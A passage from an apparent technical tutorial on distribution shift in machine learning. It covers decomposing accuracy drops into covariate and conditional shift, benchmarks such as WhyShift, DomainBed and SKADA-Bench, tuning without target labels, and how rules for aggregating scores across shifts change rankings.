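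Suppose that the labelling of hard inputs also changes, and the classifier gets 70% of them right in the source but 60% in the target. It gets 95% of easy inputs right in both. Source accuracy is still 92.5%, and target accuracy is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%, a drop of 25.5 points. For the shared distribution, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.2 / 1.1 = 0.164 for easy inputs and 0.1 × 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.089 for hard ones, or 64.8% and 35.2% after rescaling to sum to 100%.

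| Inputs | Labels | Accuracy | Loss since the row above | Cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 92.5% | | |
| Shared | Source | 86.2% | 6.3 points | Inputs |
| Shared | Target | 82.7% | 3.5 points | Labelling |
| Target | Target | 67.0% | 15.7 points | Inputs |

The change in P(Y|X) accounts for 3.5 of the 25.5 points, or 14%, but this share depends on the distribution of inputs used for the comparison. Losing ten points on hard inputs lowers overall accuracy by 1 point if 10% of inputs are hard, as in the source, and by 8 points if 80% are, as in the target. The classifier would therefore do 8 points better in the target under the old labelling rule, which is 31% of the drop. Cai and colleagues tried other definitions of the shared distribution and found that their conclusions changed little. Taking the smaller of p(x) and q(x), for instance, gives 3.3 points here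 instead of 3.5. But all their definitions concentrate on the overlap between source and target, so this agreement does not extend to a comparison on target inputs.

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on shifts whose cause they knew. They trained a classifier on census data from West Virginia to predict whether someone has a job, and left out education on purpose. People in Maryland tend to be better educated. With education left out, this difference in inputs becomes conditional shift, because the same recorded characteristics go with a different chance of employment in Maryland. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. DISDE attributed 6.3 points of the loss to the change in P(Y|X), with a standard error of about 1 point, and 2.1 points to the change in inputs. When Cai and colleagues added education and retrained on West Virginia, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

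They also made two shifts in the inputs by changing the ages in the training data. A classifier trained only on people up to 25 lost about 17.4 points on the general population, and DISDE attributed 17.2 of them to inputs that were rare or absent in the source. When the source included older people but had too many young ones, the loss was about 7.5 points, and the part due to P(Y|X) was again close to zero. Reweighting this second source raised target accuracy from 69% to 80%. The first source had no older people to reweight, so raising accuracy from 66% to 73% required new data from all ages.

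The same decomposition works on a network's internal features instead of its raw inputs. Cai and colleagues used it to find out why DANN did not help on satellite images, where the source images dated from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 or later. DANN is an adaptation method that trains a network to produce features from which the domain is hard to recognise. With ordinary training, DISDE attributed the whole drop in accuracy, about 7.4 points, to changes in the distribution of the features. With DANN, that part fell to 1.7 points, but the part due to changes in the relation between features and labels rose from about zero to 5.3. Target accuracy was no better, although a domain classifier applied to DANN's features would have indicated that most of the shift was gone.

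DISDE compares one pair of domains at a time and works only for metrics that are averages over examples, such as accuracy. It does not apply directly to the F1 score or worst-subgroup accuracy. Other methods look for more specific causes. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) attributes a change in performance to several simultaneous shifts, such as changes in particular input variables. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) first looks for subgroups with an unacceptably large drop in performance, then for the variables that explain the drop.

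### WhyShift

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied DISDE to a whole benchmark, WhyShift. Its five datasets come from the US census and from traffic records. The census tasks are to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, has changed address or has public health insurance. The traffic tasks are to predict whether an accident is severe and whether a taxi ride takes more than half an hour. Source and target are usually different states or cities, but in one setting they are different years.

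Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods, trying 200 combinations of settings for each method on each source-target pair, and trained more than 86,000 models. The methods include logistic regression, neural networks and tree ensembles such as XGBoost, which combine many decision trees. Others use distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains a model for the worst case among distributions close to the source. The comparison also includes techniques for imbalanced classes and for fairness.

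The table shows the seven source-target pairs selected for close study. The drop and the share due to P(Y|X) are for the best XGBoost model. R² measures how well a straight line fits target accuracy against source accuracy across all methods and settings, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Task | Shift | Accuracy drop (points) | Conditional share | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
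| Change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Taxi ride | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
| Health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Income | Young → old, California | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

The last pair is artificial. Liu and colleagues built it from Californians of different ages because they found few natural pairs in which a change in the inputs was the main cause of the accuracy drop. About 80% of the source and 20% of the target are young. This is almost purely a covariate shift, but accuracy still drops more than it does for California → Puerto Rico.

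#### California → Puerto Rico

To find where the labelling differed, Liu and colleagues trained one model on source labels and another on target labels, both weighted towards the shared distribution. They then fitted a small decision tree to the differences between the two models' predictions. For XGBoost, the tree identified college-educated people with roughly full-time jobs in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Many of these jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so the researchers added a column for English proficiency from the census database.

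With this column, the accuracy loss from California to Puerto Rico fell from 10.3 to 2.1 points. The preprint by Liu and colleagues reports that accuracy barely changed in California, from 81.7% to 81.8%, but rose in Puerto Rico from 71.4% to 79.7%. The same column made no significant difference for California → South Dakota, where 65% of a 9.9-point drop was conditional. A missing variable that explains one shift may therefore be irrelevant to another shift from the same source.

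A classifier whose accuracy drops only slightly can still perform poorly on the target. In the census sample, 89.4% of people in Puerto Rico earn no more than $50,000, compared with 58.9% in California. Always predicting the lower income class would be right about 89% of the time in Puerto Rico, well above the classifier's 79.7%. The difference in class proportions also complicates the diagnosis. Label shift changes P(Y|X), as in the example of the feverish patients, so the conditional part of the loss may include some label shift. Cai and colleagues note that DISDE can test for label shift if the analyst uses Y in place of X.

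#### How common conditional shift is

The published paper gives two figures for how often conditional shift is the main cause of a large drop: 80% in the introduction and 87.2% in the results section and appendix. The latter two define the 87.2% as the share of pairs with a drop of more than 8 points in which P(Y|X) accounts for over half of the drop. In 70.2% of these pairs, P(Y|X) accounts for over 60% of the drop.

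The introduction and the results section both give 169 as the number of pairs with large drops, but the appendix shows that 169 is the number of all pairs in the selected settings, whatever their drop. Three census settings have one source state and 50 targets each, the accident data adds 13 target states, and the taxi data and the comparison over time add three targets each. The number of pairs with large drops must be smaller, since no whole number of pairs out of 169 rounds to 87.2%. Only totals of 47, 94 or 141 are consistent with both percentages. The pairs also share just a few sources, so they are far from independent.

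Even so, the finding is a good reason not to assume covariate shift in tables of this kind. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause the conditional shift, and that images and text are less affected because the input usually contains most of what determines the label. The choice of domains also matters. When they divided common tabular benchmarks by sex and race instead, a classifier trained on the largest group usually did nearly as well on the smallest group as one trained for that group, which suggests little conditional shift.

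#### Correlations and rankings

In the two pairs dominated by changes in the inputs, source accuracy predicts target accuracy fairly well, with R² of 0.749 and 0.841. In the other five, R² is at most 0.511. These five are exceptions to accuracy on the line, the pattern that models with higher source accuracy also have higher target accuracy. Among them, a larger conditional share does not mean a weaker correlation. The taxi pair has the largest share and the highest R² of the five, while the accident pair has the smallest share and almost no correlation. Seven hand-picked pairs support a rough contrast between the two groups, but not a formula for predicting how reliable source accuracy will be.

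Method rankings also changed from shift to shift, especially on California → Puerto Rico and Mississippi → Hawaii. DRO methods were competitive on Mississippi → Hawaii, the taxi data and young → old, but did worse elsewhere. Tree ensembles had competitive target accuracy on six of the seven pairs. They lost about as much accuracy between source and target as other methods did, so their advantage probably came from fitting the source better. The imbalance and fairness methods were built on XGBoost but did not clearly improve on it. In the wider benchmark, rankings varied a lot between targets even when the task and source stayed the same. A method that performs best under a covariate shift may therefore be a poor choice under a conditional shift, and a label such as "census data" is not enough to tell which kind of shift a new pair will have.

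### Reviewers with different rating habits

Text data can have conditional shift too, when the label depends on who assigns it. One customer may give four stars to a product that "does the job", while another gives it three. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies this in Amazon-WILDS, a set of product reviews in which each reviewer is a domain. The training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the test set has 100,050 reviews by 1,334 other people.

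If reviewers differ in how they turn opinions into stars, information about the reviewer should help to predict the rating. Zhu and colleagues added 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings, to the classifier's input. Average accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%. Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, which reflects performance on the reviewers whose ratings the classifier predicts poorly, rose from 55.1% to 56.4%. These gains are not much larger than the variation between training runs, which without the extra reviews was 1.1 points for average accuracy and 0.8 points for the 10th percentile. The extra text could also help for other reasons, such as showing what kind of product the person usually buys, so the result is consistent with different rating habits but does not measure them directly.

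A second dataset gives more direct evidence, because four or five people labelled each sentence for sentiment. They disagreed about 40% of the time, and since they read identical text, the disagreement had to come from differences between the labellers. Adding their demographic profiles raised test accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%. Age and region seem unlikely to explain so much disagreement, so this result calls for checking whether the profiles reveal the labels in some other way.

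For contrast, Zhu and colleagues used PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. An object's label doesn't depend on the style, so a single labelling rule should work for all four domains. Adding a description of the style raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.6 points with small image models and by 0 to 0.8 points with large ones. This agrees with their theory that when one rule fits every domain, domain information can help only a model too limited to learn that rule. With labelled data from many domains, an experimenter can therefore look for conditional shift by giving a flexible model the domain information and checking whether accuracy improves.

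### Measuring the distance between domains

Many papers summarise a shift as a single distance. Total variation, for example, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. With source and target pools of equal size, the best possible accuracy of a domain classifier is (1 + total variation) / 2. In the example of easy and hard inputs, total variation is 0.7, so the best accuracy is 85%, as before.

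*MASH-Bench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) compared three measures of distance between datasets on the six unordered pairs formed by four databases of mass shootings in the United States. Models were trained to classify incidents by severity on three of the databases and tested on the fourth. They identified 68% to 89% of the most severe incidents in the three smaller, curated databases, but only 20% in the Gun Violence Archive.

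| Pair | Wasserstein | Total variation | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun Violence Archive and Kaggle | 7.77 | 0.69 | 0.138 |
| Gun Violence Archive and Mother Jones | 9.41 | 0.64 | 0.135 |
| Gun Violence Archive and Stanford | 8.18 | 0.48 | 0.135 |
| Kaggle and Mother Jones | 5.01 | 0.42 | 0.243 |
| Kaggle and Stanford | 1.66 | 0.26 | 0.169 |
| Mother Jones and Stanford | 4.32 | 0.29 | 0.153 |

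The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Sharma and Sharma averaged this distance over the numerical columns and total variation over the categorical columns. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all columns jointly, using a measure of similarity between examples. The Gun Violence Archive is the furthest from the other datasets on both column averages. However, the three pairs that include it are the closest of the six on MMD, although the models failed on those pairs.

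The column averages are not a reliable guide either. The classifier did not use two of the three numerical columns, the year and the number of victims, as inputs. The number of victims also defines the severity class, so part of the Wasserstein distance reflects a change in the labels. The distances between Kaggle and Stanford are the smallest because 90.5% of the Kaggle incidents match one in the Stanford database.

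The Gun Violence Archive lacks five columns that the other databases have, including age, gender and type of location. In a more informative test, Sharma and Sharma blanked these columns in every database and repeated the experiment with XGBoost. The share of the most severe incidents that the classifier detected in the curated databases fell from between 54% and 80% to zero, although the dates and class proportions had not changed. The missing columns are therefore enough to produce a failure of this kind. The 20% figure is very uncertain because the archive contains at most 11 incidents in the top class, depending on the definition. Its mean and standard deviation over five runs match those of one run that detected all of these incidents and four that detected none.

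Chen and Xia match source and target inputs and use the matching to estimate the two kinds of shift separately. Simple estimates of the distance between inputs are too high when there are many features, because even two samples from the same distribution then lie far apart. Chen and Xia correct for this by splitting each sample in half, measuring the distance between halves of the same domain and subtracting it, in squared form, from the distance between domains.

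Chen and Xia estimate conditional shift by averaging the difference between the labels of matched examples, which gives too high a value when labels are noisy. Suppose source and target are identical and 20% of the labels in each are wrong at random. Two examples with the same correct label will then disagree 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time, although P(Y|X) has not changed. They prove that this bias disappears when each input has only one possible label and is otherwise limited by the unavoidable prediction error. On 120 families of enzymes, their combined bound on the error followed the measured error closely, and conditional shift was the main reason for poor predictions. On PACS the bound was much looser, though it still rose and fell with the error.

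P(X) and P(Y|X) may also both change a little everywhere. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (Zhang and Rothenhäusler, 2026) compares sales records from pairs of shops. It combines the inputs and the outcome into uncorrelated variables, then divides the difference in means for each variable by the amount expected from sampling noise. The results were roughly normally distributed, but more widely spread than noise would explain. That pattern fits a model in which many small random changes affect P(X) and P(Y|X) together. For such pairs, it is more useful to ask how much each distribution contributed to the shift than which one changed.

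### When source and target do not overlap

In the Mushrooms data, stalk shape alone separates source from target. A domain classifier that receives this column is always right, and p(x) · q(x) is zero for every input, so the shared distribution does not exist. Software may still produce a decomposition, because an estimated probability is rarely exactly 0 or 1. The result then depends on the few examples whose estimated probabilities happened to be furthest from 0 and 1.

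The weights w partly reveal this problem. A common measure of how many examples a weighted average effectively uses is (sum of w)² / (sum of w²). If 50 of 5,000 source examples have a weight of 0.5 and the rest have 0.001, the result is about 72 equally weighted examples. Removing the stalk-shape column would restore some overlap, but any effect of stalk shape on whether a mushroom is poisonous would then count as conditional shift, just as the effect of education did in Maryland.

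Overlap can also be missing on one side only, as when the target contains inputs that the source lacks. The classifier was trained on people up to 25, but the target included many older people, and DISDE attributed the loss on them to the change in inputs. This was correct here because Cai and colleagues had changed only the ages. In general, though, a source without older people is consistent with any labelling rule for them, as with the cut at age 40. A conditional share of zero therefore applies only to inputs found in both domains.

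Overlap is even smaller when the inputs are whole texts. Words such as "chapter" or "blender" identify the category of many Amazon reviews, so full-text reviews of books and kitchen goods overlap very little. Features from a pretrained network may overlap more, but the decomposition then depends on the features, as with the satellite images. Chen and Xia's matching method gives a number even without any overlap, because it assumes that inputs close to each other by the chosen distance are comparable. To learn how the labelling rule behaves outside the overlap, an experimenter has to collect labelled source examples there or, if that is impossible, should report what share of the target lies outside it.

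## Setting reference scores and tuning without target labels

Whether a target accuracy of 75% is good depends on the shift. Random guessing among the 31 classes in Office31 is right about 3% of the time, so a classifier that scores 75% there has learned a lot. But if 80% of the target examples belong to one class, a program that always names that class beats 75%. So the experimenter needs four reference scores for each shift: chance, held-out source accuracy, the source-only classifier's score, and the target-trained ceiling.

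### Telling a hard target from a failed transfer

Chance is the accuracy a program can reach without looking at the input. It is 1/k for k equally common classes, and otherwise the share of the most common class in the target, which was about 89% for income in Puerto Rico. A score far below chance usually means that a pattern from the source has reversed in the target, as when someone swaps the labels "cat" and "dog".

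Held-out source accuracy measures how well the classifier learned the original task. The source-only score shows how much of that accuracy remains on the target without any correction. The ceiling is the target score of the same type of classifier trained on labelled target data, with the same inputs and a similar amount of training data.

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise actions from video and sound. One of their datasets, EPIC-Kitchens, has eight kinds of action filmed in three kitchens. Another, HAC, has seven kinds of action performed by humans, animals and cartoon characters. The table shows two shifts, each with two domains pooled as the source and the third as the target.

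| Score (%) | First kitchen | Cartoons |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, if classes are equally common | 12.5 | 14.3 |
| Source accuracy | 76.5 | 95.0 |
| Source-only classifier on the target | 57.5 | 53.4 |
| Target-trained ceiling | 60.2 | 88.5 |

The source accuracy here is a stand-in. It averages the scores of two networks, each trained and tested within one of the source domains.

The two source-only scores look alike, and both are far below source accuracy. The ceiling separates them:

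source accuracy − target score = (source accuracy − ceiling) + (ceiling − target score)

The first difference on the right measures how much harder the target is, and the second measures how much accuracy the classifier loses by training elsewhere. For the first kitchen, 16.2 of the 19.0 points come from the harder target. A network trained in that kitchen gets only 60.2%, so a better transfer method could gain about 3 points. For the cartoons, 35.1 of the 41.6 points come from failed transfer.

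The ceiling is only an approximate limit, and it depends on the inputs. When Dong and colleagues replaced sound with optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves, the ceiling for the first kitchen rose to 65.5%. Other classifiers can exceed it. CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text from the web, scored 93.8% on the human actions in HAC without training on the dataset, above the ceiling of 92.8%. It also scored 83.9% on the cartoons, but its pretraining data probably included many cartoons, so it had information that the other networks lacked.

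Training on too little target data can set the ceiling too low. In SKADA-Bench's brain-signal data, neural networks trained on the target session did worse than source-only networks for four of the nine people. Each session has 288 recordings, which leaves about 58 for testing. An accuracy of 60% on 58 recordings has a standard error of more than 6 percentage points.

The gap between the source-only score and the ceiling depends on the type of classifier as well as the data. On a simulated covariate shift, Lalou and colleagues report a source-only accuracy of 80% and a ceiling of 91% for logistic regression. For a support vector machine, which can draw curved boundaries between classes, the figures are 88% and 92%. For XGBoost, both are 89%.

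The ceiling is sometimes only slightly above the source-only score. Only three of the twelve Amazon shifts in SKADA-Bench have a gap of more than 3 points, so even a perfect adaptation method would barely improve the result on the other nine. When the gap is large, unlabelled target data may not be enough to close it. For DSLR → Amazon in Office31, Lalou and colleagues found no method without deep learning that solved the problem.

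### How target labels get into tuning

Most methods have hyperparameters, which are settings the experimenter chooses before training, such as the learning rate or how strongly the method pulls source and target features together. Experimenters normally try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out labelled data. In real use, an adaptation method has no labelled target data, so choosing its hyperparameters by target accuracy relies on information that would not be available.

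Luck inflates the score further if the same target examples are used to choose the settings and to report the final score. An accuracy of 75% on 470 examples has a standard error of 2 points. If 20 settings are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will on average score 3.7 points above its true accuracy. Keeping separate target examples for the final score removes this inflation, but the choice of settings still depends on target labels.

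Lalou and colleagues checked how the original papers tuned 17 adaptation methods. Four methods had nothing to tune. They found no validation procedure for five others, although some of these papers fixed their settings by a rule. One paper tuned on a subset of the target data, and it was unclear which data several others used. This alone makes the published gains for these methods hard to compare.

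### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed to compare domain generalization methods under identical conditions. The paper tested nine algorithms on seven image datasets, each time holding out one domain as the target and training on all the others. One of the nine, empirical risk minimization (ERM), is plain training that minimises the average error over the pooled sources. DANN, CORAL and two related methods try to make features similar across the sources. Others give more weight to sources with larger errors or train on blends of images from different sources.

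Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters for each algorithm and held-out domain. They split every domain 80/20 and used the smaller parts only to choose between combinations. They ran the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, splits and starting weights, so their error bars include the variation from the random search. Altogether they trained 45,900 networks.

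They then applied three selection rules to the results:

- Training-domain validation pools the held-out examples from all the sources and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that the target resembles the sources.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains with one source missing, tests on that source, and repeats this for each source. It picks the settings with the best average and retrains on all the sources. The assumption here is that the target differs from the sources in the way they differ from each other.
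- Test-domain validation picks the settings with the highest accuracy on labelled target examples. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to run a benchmark. They limited it to 20 looks at the target per algorithm, all at the end of training.

| Selection rule | Plain training | Best specialised method | Worst specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 67.2 | 65.5 |
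| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.8 | 64.7 | 61.1 |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9 | 69.4 | 68.2 |

The figures are average accuracies in percent over the seven datasets. Under any one tuning rule, no specialised method beats plain training by more than one point. Changing the rule changes the accuracy of plain training by up to 5.1 points, although most of the loss with leave-one-domain-out validation comes from a single dataset. Tuning a specialised method on target labels and the baseline on the sources would make even the worst specialised method appear to win, by 68.2% to 67.0%.

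Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that carefully implemented plain training matched the specialised methods. It also beat the best previously published results. On PACS, for example, it averaged 85.7%, compared with 84.5%. They suspect that the larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and careful tuning explain the improvement, and note that some competing methods might also benefit from these techniques. A source-only baseline is thus a fair reference only if it gets the same network, augmentation and tuning effort as the method under test.

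Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes an algorithm also specify how to choose its settings. Without target labels, that choice depends on an assumption about the target, as the algorithm itself does.

### Does plain training still match specialised methods?

Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison for inputs such as video, sound, text and motor vibrations. They trained 7,402 networks, using either plain training or one of eight specialised methods, with training-domain validation throughout. As in DomainBed, they found that the specialised methods offer only marginal gains and that none is consistently best.

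Their tables support the second half of that better than the first. They include ten comparisons of average accuracy with several sources, across different datasets and kinds of input. MOOSA, which adds tasks such as predicting one kind of input from another, beats plain training in all ten, by 1.0 to 8.3 points. Two other methods also win all ten. However, choosing these three after seeing the target scores uses target labels. MBCD, the best method on EPIC-Kitchens with video and sound, gained 5.1 points there but fell slightly below plain training in diagnosing motor faults.

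Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, report a clearer gain on four of DomainBed's datasets. Their method, RC-ALIGN, pulls examples of the same class together across sources and holds out some sources during training to simulate unseen ones. With training-domain validation, it averaged 73.0%, compared with 68.9% for plain training. Plain training averaged about 69.5% on the same four datasets in DomainBed, so the baseline does not look artificially weak. SWAD, a 2021 method that looks for network weights where small changes barely affect the error, averaged 72.0% in the same comparison.

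DomainBed's finding is therefore best read as a result about eight methods available in 2020. Some newer methods appear to gain 3 or 4 points on the same images, although the figures for RC-ALIGN come from its developers. The choice of pretrained model can matter far more. CLIP averaged 91.1% on HAC without being trained on it, while the best specialised method using video and sound reached 71.0%. But on EPIC-Kitchens, where the actions are harder to tell apart, CLIP got 33.0% and plain training got 59.8%.

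### Nested cross-validation

Unlabelled target inputs can help choose a classifier's settings as well as train it. SKADA-Bench uses them for both in nested cross-validation, where an inner loop picks the settings and an outer loop measures the resulting performance.

The books → kitchen pair has 2,000 reviews in each domain. The outer loop sets aside 400 reviews from each domain for the final test and leaves 1,600. The inner loop splits those into 1,280 for training and 320 for validation, and hides all the target labels. For every combination of settings, the program adapts a classifier on the training reviews and computes a score from the validation reviews. It repeats this on five random inner splits, averages the scores and keeps the best combination. It then trains a new classifier on all 1,600 reviews from each domain and tests it on the 400 kitchen reviews.

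The outer loop also runs five times. For each shift, a method with nine combinations of settings therefore needs 9 × 5 × 5 = 225 trial runs and five final runs. Lalou and colleagues limited the inner loop to four hours and chose the underlying classifier beforehand by its accuracy on the source.

### Scoring settings without labels

The formula that computes the validation score is known as a scorer. SKADA-Bench includes six that need no target labels:

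- Importance-weighted accuracy is accuracy on labelled source examples, with more weight on those that resemble the target.
- Deep embedded validation applies the same idea to a model's internal features and adds a correction to make the estimate less variable.
- Prediction entropy measures how uncertain the classifier is about the target inputs, and favours settings that make it more certain.
- Soft neighborhood density compares the predictions for every pair of target inputs and computes an entropy from their similarities.
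- Circular validation adapts from source to target, labels the target with the result, adapts back using those labels, and counts how many of the true source labels it recovers.
- MixVal blends target inputs, derives labels for the blends from the classifier's own predictions, and checks whether the classifier agrees with them.

Importance weighting can correct the choice of setting in the earlier example, where 90% of source inputs and 20% of target inputs are easy. Suppose one setting gives 95% accuracy on easy inputs and 70% on hard ones, and another gives 92% and 80%. The first has higher source accuracy, at 92.5% against 90.8%. Weighting easy inputs by 0.22 and hard ones by 8 changes these scores to 75.0% and 82.4%, which are the target accuracies. This works because only the distribution of inputs changed and both kinds occur in the source. Under a conditional shift, the same calculation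 could lead to the wrong choice.

The other scorers can fail even when the density ratios are right. A classifier that confidently puts every target input in the same class has the lowest possible prediction entropy. Circular validation can miss an error that cancels out. If the method swaps two classes on the way to the target and swaps them again on the way back, it recovers every source label despite getting every target label wrong.

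Lalou and colleagues compared the scores with target accuracy across methods, datasets and inner splits. The correlation was 0.71 for circular validation, 0.56 for importance-weighted accuracy, 0.34 for MixVal and at most 0.06 for the other three. Even the two best are imprecise, since a score near 1 could go with any accuracy between 50% and 100%. These correlations also pool easy and hard datasets. A scorer could therefore correlate well with accuracy by giving higher scores to digits than to office objects, which are harder, but tuning requires it to rank different settings on the same shift.

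### What the missing labels cost

Lalou and colleagues also ran the inner loop with target labels, which shows how much accuracy the unsupervised scorers lose. The table gives the gain over the source-only classifier in percentage points, averaged over the eight real datasets. The gains are calculated from scores rounded to whole points, so differences of a few tenths mean little.

| Method | Gain, tuned without target labels | Gain, tuned with target labels | Loss |
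|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 3.9 | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| Linear optimal transport | 5.6 | 7.4 | 1.8 |
| Kernel mean matching | −1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Entropic optimal transport | 2.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| Joint principal components | 0.9 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Subspace alignment | 3.9 | 7.4 | 3.5 |

The 20 methods without deep learning lose only about one point on average when tuned without target labels. But their gains are also small, so a loss of this size can change whether a method appears to help. Kernel mean matching goes from slightly helpful to slightly harmful. Joint principal components, which projects source and target onto their shared main directions of variation, loses about four fifths of its gain. Subspace alignment and linear optimal transport tie when tuned with target labels but differ by 1.7 points without them. CORAL loses least, probably because it has almost nothing to tune.

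Losses on single datasets can be much larger. Subspace alignment falls from 91% to 78% on Mushrooms, kernel mean matching from 66% to 57% on the Amazon reviews, and the deep version of CORAL from 82% to 77% on Office31. A few methods did slightly better without target labels, which can happen when the labelled validation sets are small or the differences between settings are mostly noise.

The results that SKADA-Bench presents as realistic still depend on target labels. For each method, Lalou and colleagues report results with the scorer that has the highest average target accuracy over all the real datasets. This uses much less target information than tuning every shift on its labels, because it allows only one choice among six scorers for all eight datasets. But it still makes the losses in the table look somewhat smaller than they would be if the scorer had to be chosen without target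 labels. Circular validation was best for ten of the 20 methods and importance-weighted accuracy for five. Prediction entropy was best for two, despite its near-zero correlation with accuracy, which suggests that some of these choices are due to luck.

An experimenter can avoid the problem by naming one scorer before the study starts. An experimenter with several labelled datasets can instead choose the scorer using all but one of them and report the result on the one left out.

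## Combining many shifts into one score

After the final tests, the experimenter has one score for each shift. Papers usually combine these scores into a single number, and the method of combining them can change which classifier looks better.

Suppose an experimenter tests two classifiers on six shifts, each with two equally common classes. Classifier A scores 90% on five shifts and 48% on the sixth. Classifier B scores 83% on all six. Both average 83%, even though A does no better than guessing on the sixth shift.

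### The rules and what they measure

The table applies seven rules to A and B. The m shifts have accuracies a₁ to aₘ and n₁ to nₘ test examples. For the pooled score, the shift on which A fails has 200 of the 10,000 test examples, and the other five have 1,960 each. For the average of dataset averages, that shift and one other belong to one dataset, and the other four belong to a second.

| Rule | Formula | Question | A | B |
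|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro average | (a₁ + … + aₘ) / m | How accurate is the classifier on a random shift? | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Average over pooled examples | (n₁a₁ + … + nₘaₘ) / (n₁ + … + nₘ) | How accurate is it on a random test example? | 89.2 | 83.0 |
| Average of dataset averages | Mean of each dataset's macro average | How accurate is it on a random shift from a random dataset? | 79.5 | 83.0 |
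| Median | Middle value of the sorted scores | How accurate is it on a typical shift? | 90.0 | 83.0 |
| Mean rank | Mean of its places on the m shifts | How high does it usually place among its competitors? | 1.17 | 1.83 |
| Worst-shift score | Smallest of a₁, …, aₘ | How accurate is it on the shift where it does worst? | 48.0 | 83.0 |
| Quantile at level 0.9 | Highest accuracy reached on at least 90% of the shifts | What accuracy does it reach on nearly every shift? | 48.0 | 83.0 |

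A and B tie on the macro average because A leads by 7 points on each of five shifts and trails by 35 on the sixth. If the sixth shift holds a share w of the test examples, A's pooled accuracy is 90 − 42w percent, so A wins the pooled comparison when w is below one sixth and loses when it is above. A weight of 2% is right if only 2% of future inputs will come from that setting. But if the shift has 200 examples only because labels were expensive to collect there, the pooled score makes A's failure look less important than it is.

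In an average of dataset averages, a shift's weight depends on how many shifts its dataset has. If the failed shift belonged to the dataset with four shifts instead of the one with two, A's score would rise from 79.5% to 84.8%, and A would overtake B.

The median doesn't reflect how badly a classifier fails on a shift. A's median would still be 90% if A scored zero on the sixth shift, or on two of the six. This insensitivity is useful if a few shifts have faulty labels, but it also hides real failures.

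Mean rank ignores the size of differences too. A beats B on five shifts out of six, so A's mean rank is (5 × 1 + 2) / 6 = 1.17 and B's is 1.83. Ranks make it possible to combine tasks with different scales, such as accuracy on two classes and on 65, but they depend on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose someone adds five weaker variants of B that score 78% to 82% on every shift. On the five good shifts, they rank below both A and B, so A's and B's ranks don't change. On the sixth, they all rank between B and A, so A drops from second to seventh. A's mean rank becomes 2.0 while B's stays at 1.83, so B now ranks higher even though neither classifier's scores have changed.

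### One dataset in DomainBed's average

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz average twice, first over the domains of each dataset and then over the seven datasets. Each of Colored MNIST's three domains therefore counts twice as much as each of DomainNet's six. Pooling the examples would instead give DomainNet the most weight, because it contains about 74% of all the images.

Plain training's average falls from 67.0% to 63.8% under leave-one-domain-out validation, mostly because its accuracy on Colored MNIST drops from 52.0% to 34.2%. That 17.8-point drop on one of seven datasets lowers the overall average by 2.5 points, about 79% of the total change. The average over the other six datasets falls only from 69.5% to 68.7%.

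#### How Colored MNIST works

Colored MNIST is an artificial variant of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, deliberately built to contain conditional shift. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) describes its design. The classifier has to distinguish digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. Because of random noise in the labels, the shape of the digit gives the correct class only 75% of the time in every domain. Each digit also has one of two colours. A digit in the first colour belongs to the first class 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and only 10% in the third, where the relation between colour and class is therefore reversed.

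The appendix by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gives the accuracy of plain training on each domain, with the other two as sources:

| Selection rule | 90% domain | 80% domain | Reversed domain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 46.0 | 46.6 | 10.0 | 34.2 |
| Test-domain validation | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 | 58.5 |

The average of 52.0% on two classes is near chance because it combines two scores close to the 75% that shape allows with one far below chance. When the reversed domain is the target, colour predicts the class correctly 90% and 80% of the time in the two sources, which is more often than shape does. A network that learns to rely on colour alone will then be right 10% of the time in the target, which is exactly the published score. When one of the other domains is the target, the reversed domain is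 among the sources. Colour then predicts the class correctly only about half the time over the pooled sources, so the network has to learn shape.

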